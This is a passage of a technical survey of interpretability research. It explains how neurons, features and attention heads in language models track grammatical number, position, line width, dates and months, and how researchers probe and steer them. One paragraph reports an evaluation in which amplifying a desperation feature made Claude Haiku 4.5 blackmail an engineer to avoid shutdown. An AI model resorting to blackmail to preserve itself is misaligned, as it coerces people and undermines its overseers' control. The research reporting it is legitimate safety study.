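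Unit 1150 has exceptionally strong positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally strong negative weights to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored values instead of updating them at new nouns. It controls them only partly, because each gate also receives input from many other units. The remaining syntax units had no clear connection to the number units. The evidence comes mostly from reading weights. Overwriting unit 1150 halfway through a sentence and measuring the effect on unit 776 would test this influence directly.

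Mechanisms this small also appear in other networks. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the ablations on 20 networks trained on Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. In every network, switching off fewer than four units reduced accuracy on agreement with a plural subject across a singular attractor to chance. Switching off more took it below chance, because the damaged networks defaulted to the singular. Grammatical gender depended on similarly few units. In some networks, a single unit handled both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other.

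The Italian study also used the mechanism to predict an error. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network must keep track of two subjects at once. If it can store only one subject's number (singular or plural) over a long distance, it will store that of "boy" and should make errors on "watches". The network did perform below chance on such inner verbs. Italian speakers made more errors there than on the outer verb but stayed above chance. Correctly predicting a new failure supports the label much more strongly than summarising known successes would.

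In transformers, the effects of ablation are weaker and more spread out. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on 67 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they zeroed the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences (768 units in GPT-2 XL). Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.91 in Google's Gemma.

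The comparison with the LSTM's two units is unfair, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units by their activation, not by how much damage changing each one did. Their units are also entries of the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status. Searching the feed-forward neurons one at a time might find a smaller set, but probably not one as small as two, since Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred neurons to control "is" and "are" in Llama.

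### Moving a hidden state into another prompt

Overwriting requires a guess about what a unit tracks. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, avoid the guess by letting the model put a hidden state into words. They work with the whole vector at one position, not with a single unit. They run the model on a source prompt and save the vector $h_i^{\ell}$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. Then they run the model on a second prompt and replace one of its vectors:

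$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The function $f$ often leaves the vector unchanged, but it can translate the vector between models of different sizes. The second prompt makes the model describe whatever it receives. For example, the prompt might list three names, each followed by a short description, and end with a placeholder, "x". The saved vector replaces the vector at "x", and the model writes the next description.

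One example follows the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna, a chat model with 13 billion parameters. The vector comes from the last token of the name each time:

| Source layer | Description the model wrote | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | a country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort | a princess, no one in particular |
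| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, no one in particular |
| 6 | Diana (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles | the person |

Descriptions from the early layers cover only the last word, and those from each later layer take in more of the words before it. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions were about Great Britain and the Great Depression before they were about Alexander. Across 400 people, places and other subjects, half of them popular and half obscure, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over roughly the first five layers and then slowly less so. Descriptions of obscure subjects matched Wikipedia's much less well.

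The dates in the sixth layer's description, "1961–1997", don't appear in the source prompt and may not have been in the saved vector either. Once the vector identifies Diana, the later layers can supply the years from what the model learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the replacement can add information. Their method guarantees only that nothing from the source prompt gets in except through the saved vector.

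They also compared the method with trained probes on twelve kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a country's currency. The method was significantly better on six and worse on one. For chief executives, it was right 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe. However, they counted the method as correct if the answer appeared for any choice of target layer, so it had many attempts while the probe had only one.

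Patchscopes changes a hidden state to read it, so the description shows what someone can recover from the vector, not whether the model used it in the original prompt. In one experiment, though, the researchers used the technique to change an answer. They chose 46 two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script, where Vicuna could answer each step separately. Vicuna answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. Moving the company's vector to where it was needed for the second step raised this to 50%, again counting a question as correct if any combination of layers worked.

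### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders turn the description of hidden states into something a model can learn. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ and writes an explanation $z$ in English. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

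$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\,\cdot \mid h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Both start from training on summaries of the preceding text, written by another model, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. At that stage, the explanations typically account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. After reinforcement learning, they account for 60 to 80%.

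To test whether an explanation describes something that affects the text, the researchers edit it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta$ to the model's own activation:

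$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, lines ending in "mouse" or "house" became the most common completions. The edit worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the added vector might have made "mouse" more likely anywhere. A second experiment, with numerals, avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd integer, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited the explanation so that it described even numbers as penalised instead of rewarded, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit replaced only the word for reward, so it can't have worked by making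 particular digits more likely.

The explanations are much less reliable about details, including the dates and names that someone might want to read from a hidden state. One explanation, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones.

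In an independent evaluation, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. For each one, the preceding text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the explanations. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was discussing a real name, but gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

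Yet a second model that saw only the explanations picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The invented names suggest how both can be true. "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are wrong, but they share much of their spelling with "Grizzell", which may help the reconstructor. The 75% also isn't an error rate for claims about the model itself, because an explanation that correctly reports a planned rhyme would count as unsupported if the rhyme hadn't appeared in the text yet.

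Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the training objective. A sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also notes that nothing in the objective forces an explanation to be faithful. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

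Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A different training signal, which rewards an explanation for narrowing the range of possible activations, limited the increase.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, too many for every token of a long transcript. Anthropic's researchers therefore use the explanations to find hypotheses, which they check by other means. In one case, they rigged a code-execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without comment. The explanations suggested that the model had worked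 out the answer before it called the tool. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this, because a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question.

### Which of several similar features changes the answer?

Even an accurate description of when a feature is active may not predict what happens when someone changes it, as Anthropic's two features for "green" showed. When the researchers compared such features by their connections to later features, they weighted each connection by how often the features it links are active together, so connections that rarely matter on real text counted for less.

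In another example, three features all seemed to concern blue when the model read a question about the colour of a sapphire. Their connections suggested that one was about colour in general and another about the red, green and blue channels of a screen. Only the third led the model to name the colour blue, and only inhibiting that feature changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

Anthropic presents this work as preliminary. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved prediction modestly. In the ranking test with Claude Opus 4.7, the score fell from 0.381 with top contexts and connections alone to 0.355 with the promoted words added. Lower is better, and random ordering averages 0.5.

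The same approach separated several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, but it normally recognised the test and refused. Most of the features connected to later features about discussing desperation. One connected to features about acting on desperation, and it was the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when amplified.

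## How do language models keep track of position?

Besides the distance from the start of the text or from the last line break, a model can track how much length remains. Take the start of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped so that no line is longer than 40 characters:

```
Four score and seven years ago our
fathers brought forth on this continent,
```

After "forth", the model is 56 characters into the text, 21 characters past the last line break and 19 characters short of the limit. The remaining length depends on a target, here the line width, which the model has to infer from earlier lines.

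Models seem to compute length so far and remaining length in different layers. *LARFT* (2026), a study of training models to follow length instructions, used probes to predict the length of a response. The probes worked in shallow layers at the last token, when the response was complete, but failed until about layer 10 at the first token, when the rest was still unwritten.

### Counting or recomputing

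A recurrent network's input doesn't include the step number, so if its predictions depend on position, its hidden state must contain some kind of count. A transformer has direct access to the earlier tokens, and its designers usually supply the tokens' positions too. GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Many newer models instead rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position.

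In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small recurrent networks and transformers on the same task. Each network read 1 to 20 tokens followed by a signal, then had to produce the same number of tokens and stop. The researchers swapped parts of the hidden state between sequences and found that the recurrent networks kept a single count, which rose before the signal and fell after it. Two-layer transformers without position information recomputed the answer at every step, in effect adding 1 for each token before the signal and subtracting 1 for each token after it.

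Transformers with rotary position information partly relied on it to count, unless the researchers trained them with filler tokens that broke the link between position and count. Line breaks pose a similar difficulty because the supplied positions number the tokens from the start of the text, while a line limit applies to the number of characters since the last break.

### Units that count in LSTMs

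In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) had LSTMs read a sequence of fixed length and then name the middle token, a task that rewards counting. They examined a network with 100 units that could do this perfectly for sequences of 300 tokens, and used linear regression to predict how many tokens it had read. The R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, was 0.998 using the whole cell state, 0.919 using only unit 77 and 0.901 using only unit 61. In a sequence that the paper plots, the activations of both units rise steadily up to the middle token and then fall almost to zero.

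A unit with that shape can't have an R² of 0.919 over all 300 steps. If it rose in a straight line for the first half and stayed at zero for the second, its R² would be about 0.2. The figures therefore probably cover only the steps up to the middle token. Unit 77 alone would then predict the number of tokens with a typical error of about 12, compared with about 2 for the whole cell state. Most of the precision came from combining units, even though this network had obvious counting units.

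Whether an LSTM learned the task depended heavily on its training text. Networks with 50 units managed only 10 tokens after training on random sequences, but 160 after training on real English. Both groups were tested on the same random strings of rare words.

Liu and colleagues took their regression method from Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), who asked in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* how LSTM translation networks determine when to stop. That study found that a collection of hidden units works as a counter, going up and down to regulate the length of the translation. In describing this result, Liu and colleagues write of "counting neurons", whereas Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, say that the study failed to find single units for length. Both descriptions make sense if several units share the count.

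Moon and colleagues looked for units that track length in transformers that summarise sentences. In Llama 2 13B, they tested how well each of the 5,120 units in the second layer's attention output predicted the number of tokens written so far. They then multiplied the best units by a constant during generation. When the prompt gave detailed length information, scaling only the best unit by a positive factor shortened the summaries, and a negative factor lengthened them. With less specific prompts, positive factors didn't shorten the text. Scaling the units least related to length had little effect, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the changes in length.

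### Positional neurons

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) was the first systematic search for position neurons in large transformers. The researchers studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A feed-forward neuron in these models is either exactly zero or active, so they could record how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 token positions in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code.

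Voita and colleagues then scored every neuron by the mutual information between its activity and the position, the same measure that Kádár and colleagues used for kinds of context. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69. They called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05.

The researchers began the search after noticing neurons that were active only at the first few positions. Their threshold excludes such neurons. A neuron active only on the first ten tokens scores about 0.03, or 0.045 with base-2 logarithms. The search was systematic, but it favoured neurons that divide the text into large regions.

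In the smaller models, the most common type of position-tracking neuron switches on and off repeatedly as the position increases. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten especially clear examples. Their active ranges have similar shapes but start at different positions, and together they cover every position. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no neurons of this type. Their position-tracking neurons mostly distinguish early positions from late ones, so the larger models seem to encode absolute position less exactly.

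Positional neurons were common in the first third of the layers, became rarer, and then reappeared in the later layers with weaker patterns. Voita and colleagues also trained a small model without any position information, and it still developed strongly positional neurons, although none that switched on and off repeatedly. This is possible because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $t$ tokens gives the first token a weight of $1/t$, which depends on position.

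All of these neurons track position in tokens from the start of the text. None of the evidence shows that they help the model break lines, and the researchers didn't change the neurons to see what happened to the output.

### Breaking a line at the right width

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues give the most complete account of how a large model tracks a position in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the third line, the model predicted the line breaks with high probability at every width.

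One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line is 42 characters long. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, so the model should write it.

A language model receives text as tokens from a vocabulary, with no record of how many characters each token contains. To place a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word.

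The vectors for individual tokens encode their lengths, and five attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths into an estimate of the number of characters so far in the line. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The estimate is roughly the number of tokens times an average length of four characters, with a correction if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. The heads specialise in different stretches of the line, and their sum has an R² of 0.93 with the true count. Adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

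A linear probe on the residual stream after these layers predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but the model represents the count along several directions rather than one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for every count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, somewhat like a spiral staircase, and it takes six directions to capture 95% of their variation.

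The researchers also had a dictionary of 10 million sparse features for this model, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten of the features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the stretches get wider towards the end of long lines. Two or three features are active at most character counts. Dictionaries of other sizes divided the curve similarly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sparse autoencoder can also use a small group of features that together span a whole curve, so other curves may not be divided this way.

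### Why overlapping features are more precise

In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues found a line-length cell whose value declines over the line. Suppose such a cell keeps 97% of its value at each character, and whatever uses it can read the value only to within 0.02. An alternative for comparison is a set of features whose peaks are 10 characters apart. Each feature falls in a straight line from 1 at its peak to 0 at its neighbours' peaks, and is read with the same error of 0.02.

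| Characters since the break | Decaying cell | Error in the count | Active features | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.67 | about 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | about 0.14 |
| 73 | 0.11 | about 6 | 0.7 and 0.3 | about 0.14 |
| 143 | 0.01 | about 50 | 0.7 and 0.3 | about 0.14 |

Near the end of a long line, the cell changes by less than 0.001 per character, which is much smaller than the reading error. Each active feature changes by 0.1 per character at every position in the line. A cell that fell linearly from 1 to 0 over 150 characters would track position more accurately than the decaying cell, but its error would still be 3 characters.

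At this precision, covering 150 characters takes 16 features. They also have to be read together, because the feature that peaks at 70 has the value 0.7 at both 67 and 73 characters, and only the neighbouring features distinguish the two counts. Haiku's features are wider and noisier than these, and the researchers' best probes for the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters.

### Comparing the count with the line width

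The model stores the width of a line at the line-break token that ends it. An attention head can therefore compare the current count with the width by attending to that token. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every earlier one, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query.

A curve makes this comparison easy. As a simplification, put the counts on a circle, with count $i$ at angle $\omega i$, and let the head turn the width $w$ back by a small offset $\varepsilon$. The product is then

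$$q_i \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\omega(i - w + \varepsilon)\big)$$

If the range of counts covers less than one turn, the head's attention to the line break is strongest at $i = w - \varepsilon$, where $i$ is the character count, $w$ is the line width and $\varepsilon$ is the offset. With an offset of 5, this peak is at 45 characters in a 50-character line and at 95 in a 100-character line. If the model stored both the count and the width as single numbers, their product $i \times w$ would keep growing along the line, with no peak near the limit.

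Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, which they call boundary heads. In an archival version of the paper (2026), they report that the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. Inside a boundary head, the similarity is close to 1, and the best match for each width is a slightly smaller count. Heads in a random position in the same layer show almost no such pattern.

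The model uses about three boundary heads together, each with its own offset. One head's output is nearly the same when 5 characters remain as when 17 do, but the sum of the three outputs separates all the values in between.

Late in the network, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place with a line break above one without a break 91% of the time.

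### Changing the count

These descriptions come largely from averages and weights, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model. When they removed the directions that contain the count curve, the model's loss rose greatly where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. If $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$, the replacement was

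$$a \leftarrow a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They applied the replacement in three early layers and adjusted the preceding token to match. Varying $c$ changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they restricted the replacement to the six directions of the curve. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining. This is the same kind of overwriting as for the sentiment unit, but on a curve, with a separate prediction for each value.

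The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to "@@" instead of the previous line break. The model then no longer reliably predicted the next one, which had originally had a probability of 0.79.

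Inserting two odd characters might disrupt any prediction, so researchers tried 180 different pairs. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly, such as ">>" and "||", mostly come from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive. Researchers predicted this failure from the mechanism, as they did with the unmatched bracket in a Python comment.

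The account still doesn't explain how the model combines several earlier lines of slightly different lengths into one width, or how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

### Other models and other limits

Follow-ups in 2026 found the same kind of curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) first measured how often models predict the break in text wrapped at 150 characters:

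| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12–20% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 64% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 78% |

The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, so size can't explain why a much smaller Pythia model beats it by 44 points. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more, especially how much formatted text it contains. In the better models, three directions captured at least 94% of the variation between average activations. In most models, the count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 11, somewhat later than in Haiku.

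In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed the curve's three main directions from Llama 3.1 8B, which made the model's line breaks much less accurate. Removing three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

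The ablation shows that the model uses the helix, but most of the improvement came from other changes made during training. When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9.

Language models also compare a count with a target in tasks that don't involve lines. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences such as "a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always wrote exactly the requested number of words when the target was below 11. Three attention heads in layer 18 attend to the token after the number. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third just before the end.

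The same heads also work when the model has to infer the length. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length and part of a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from a prompt with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This suggests that a finished string's length is available at its closing mark, much as a line's width is available to Haiku at the line break.

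Models carry some information about how much of an answer is left to write, even though answers vary in length. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by 37 tokens on average, compared with 70 for always guessing the median and 44 for estimating the length once before the answer began and then counting down. The probe did better than the countdown, so its estimate improves as the model writes.

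In a small Qwen model, a probe's estimate of the answer's length jumped by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. This could mean that the model was now tracking a longer answer, but the probe might just respond to the word. Adding the probe's direction to Llama's residual stream made answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter, so in that model the direction affects length as well as predicting it.

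### What the lines themselves would have shown

Someone reading wrapped text from Haiku would have seen lines of roughly even length. Measuring the lines could have shown whether they stay within a fixed number of characters, regardless of word count, and whether the first word of each line would have been too long to fit on the line before. If both are true, the output depends on the character count and the length of the next word.

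Even lines in the generated text don't reveal the curve in six dimensions or the three heads with different offsets. The obvious guess would have been that the model used a single counter, like the LSTM's line cell, and any number of even lines would have been consistent with that. Readers would also have missed the model's weakness for "@@", because that string hardly ever occurs in wrapped prose.

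Looking inside the model wasn't enough by itself either. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress, partly because they hadn't yet separated the character count from the line width. They later found dozens of relevant features, but reading the passages that activated them showed only that the features were vaguely related to line breaks. The researchers could tell the features apart once they measured them on text they had wrapped themselves and plotted each one's activation against the character count.

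## Do single units stand for dates, names and numbers?

Haiku spreads its count of characters over six directions, so no single unit holds it. A date, a first name or the answer to a sum might be easier to fit into one unit, because the model has less to update as the text goes on. In the models that researchers have examined, a single neuron best captures a particular word such as "John" and captures sums much less well. Dates fall in between, depending on what the model has to do with them.

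### Neurons that follow historical time

A name can imply a date without containing one. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of 37,539 historical figures, the titles of 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each and fitted a linear probe to predict the year of death, release or publication:

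$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The rows of $A$ are the saved activations, $Y$ holds the true dates, and the second term discourages large weights. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe's R² on new names was 0.84 for death dates, 0.89 for release dates and 0.75 for headline dates. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did about equally well. Prompting the model for the date made little difference, so it seems to work out the period of a name even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

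However, a probe can produce a timeline that the model doesn't have. If the model had only one feature for each century, the probe could learn the right date as each feature's weight. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore retrained the probe with a whole century, decade or year left out and tested it on the missing block. They measured error as the share of other items whose predicted dates were closer to an item's true date than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 by chance. For historical figures in the largest model, leaving out blocks raised this error only from 0.115 to 0.119. A probe that had only memorised dates for century features would have had no date for the missing century. The researchers note that the model could still use some hierarchy of periods whose borders don't match calendar centuries.

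They then looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates. Squaring this gives 0.59, compared with an R² of 0.79 for the full probe at about the same depth. This rough comparison suggests that the neuron carries much of the information, but not all of it.

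To test whether the neuron affects the text, Gurnee and Tegmark fixed it at a range of values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". The predicted decade changed for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. It may seem odd that one neuron can do this, since all it can add to the residual stream is a multiple of one fixed vector. But suppose that the model already favours decade $d_0$, with less likely decades on both sides in a bell curve of width $s$, and that each unit of the neuron's activation $a$ adds $c$ to the logit for every step to a later decade:

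$$p(d) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-d_0)^2}{2s^2} + a\,c\,d\right)$$

The most likely decade is then $d_0 + a\,c\,s^2$. With $s = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, raising the activation $a$ by 4 moves the prediction two decades later. A single neuron can shift a prediction along a scale if other parts of the model have already set its approximate value.

The ablation results fit the label "time neuron" less well. Gurnee and Tegmark set neuron 3610 to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and recent popular culture, and listed the ten tokens whose loss rose most. Only two were digits of a year, while seven belonged to the title of a song, album or cartoon. For another time neuron, in layer 18, none of the ten was a digit. Zeroing a neuron chosen for geography raised the loss most on the word "Europe", but its list also included two year digits, as many as neuron 3610's.

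The neuron may supply an era that helps the model recall which title fits, as well as predict the year. It might equally respond to the popular culture of a period. Articles about medieval kings would help distinguish these possibilities, because they contain dates but don't discuss albums.

Gurnee and Tegmark treat what single neurons encode as a lower bound on what a model represents. They expect most features to be spread over many neurons.

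### Completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17"

Some tasks need a sharp limit, which sliding a prediction along a scale can't provide. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 is possible and anything up to 32 is not. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 such sentences. If $YY$ is the start year's last two digits and $p_y$ the probability of ending $y$, the score is

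$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

GPT-2 scored 81.7%, where 100% would mean that it never allowed an impossible year.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers fed selected parts of the network a version of the sentence with 1701 as the start year. A part that normally raises the probability of years after 1732 then does so for all years after 1701, and the score drops. This led them to seven attention heads and the last four MLP blocks. The heads find the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. When only these parts received the true start year and the rest of the network received 1701, the score was still 72.7%. It fell to −36.6% when these parts received 1701 and the rest received the true year.

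Hanna and colleagues then examined the 3,072 neurons of one of these MLPs. Most made almost no difference. The most important ones each raised some years and lowered others, but none computed "greater than" or could have done so alone. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so changing the start year from 32 to 55 can stretch, shrink or reverse its pattern over the end years, but can't move the cutoff to match.

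Several neurons together can move it. As a simplified example, take four neurons with thresholds at 10, 30, 50 and 70. Each is active when the start year is at or past its threshold, and then takes 4 off the logit of every year up to that threshold:

| Start year | Active neurons | 1705 | 1720 | 1740 | 1760 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1732 | 10, 30 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1755 | 10, 30, 50 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
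| 1775 | 10, 30, 50, 70 | −16 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

Each neuron is crude, but their sum puts the cutoff close to the right place each time. For 1732 the cutoff is 30, so the model would wrongly allow 1731. More neurons with thresholds in between would make the cutoff more precise. GPT-2's neurons are messier, but they add up in a similar way. The ten most important ones together gave a rough version of "greater than", and including more neurons made it more precise.

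The circuit isn't specific to dates. GPT-2 used nearly the same parts for "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". It also used them for "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", which it wrongly completed with a later year. Someone who found these neurons through sentences about wars would probably have called them year neurons, but they seem to respond to a range of numerals that is about to end.

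Later models may not have the same circuit, because they split years into different tokens. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 got 100% of these sentences right and Llama 3 8B got 0%. Llama 3 splits 1732 into "173" and "2", so a two-digit token presumably never followed "17" in its training data, and it produced blank space instead. The result reflects the prompt and is weak evidence about whether Llama 3 can compare years.

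### Weekdays and months on a circle

Days of the week add a difficulty of their own, because they repeat. A unit that rose from 1 on Monday to 7 on Sunday would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends of its range. A circle avoids this:

$$\text{day } k \mapsto \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Moving two days ahead is then the same rotation from any starting day. But a day's position on the circle takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. With Monday at $k = 0$, a unit that held only the cosine would have the same value for Tuesday and Sunday (0.62), for Wednesday and Saturday (−0.22), and for Thursday and Friday (−0.90).

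Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. GPT-2 had circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and the open model Mistral 7B had them for weekdays and months. The researchers then gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is":

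| Model | Weekday problems solved | Month problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would solve about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems, so GPT-2 can't do this arithmetic even though it has the circles. For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. These models therefore calculate with the day represented on the circle. But neither could do "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which is the same calculation without the weekdays.

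Why would GPT-2 have circles that it can't use? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to the frequencies with which words occur together. Let $P_{ij}$ be how often months $i$ and $j$ appear close together and $P_i$ how often month $i$ appears at all. In real text, the association between two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year:

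$$\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} \approx C(|i-j|)$$

Simple word-embedding models, which give every word one fixed vector, learn the strongest patterns in the table of associations between words. When the association between two words depends only on their distance around a loop, as with months, these patterns are pairs of cosine and sine waves. The slowest pair is the strongest, and it arranges the months in a circle. Years don't loop, so the same mathematics places them along an open curve with ripples.

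Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia as well as in large language models. The shapes largely remained after the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year. We should therefore expect a circle in a model trained on a lot of text, whether or not the model uses it to calculate. Testing whether it does requires interventions like those of Engels and colleagues.

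### Seven spokes

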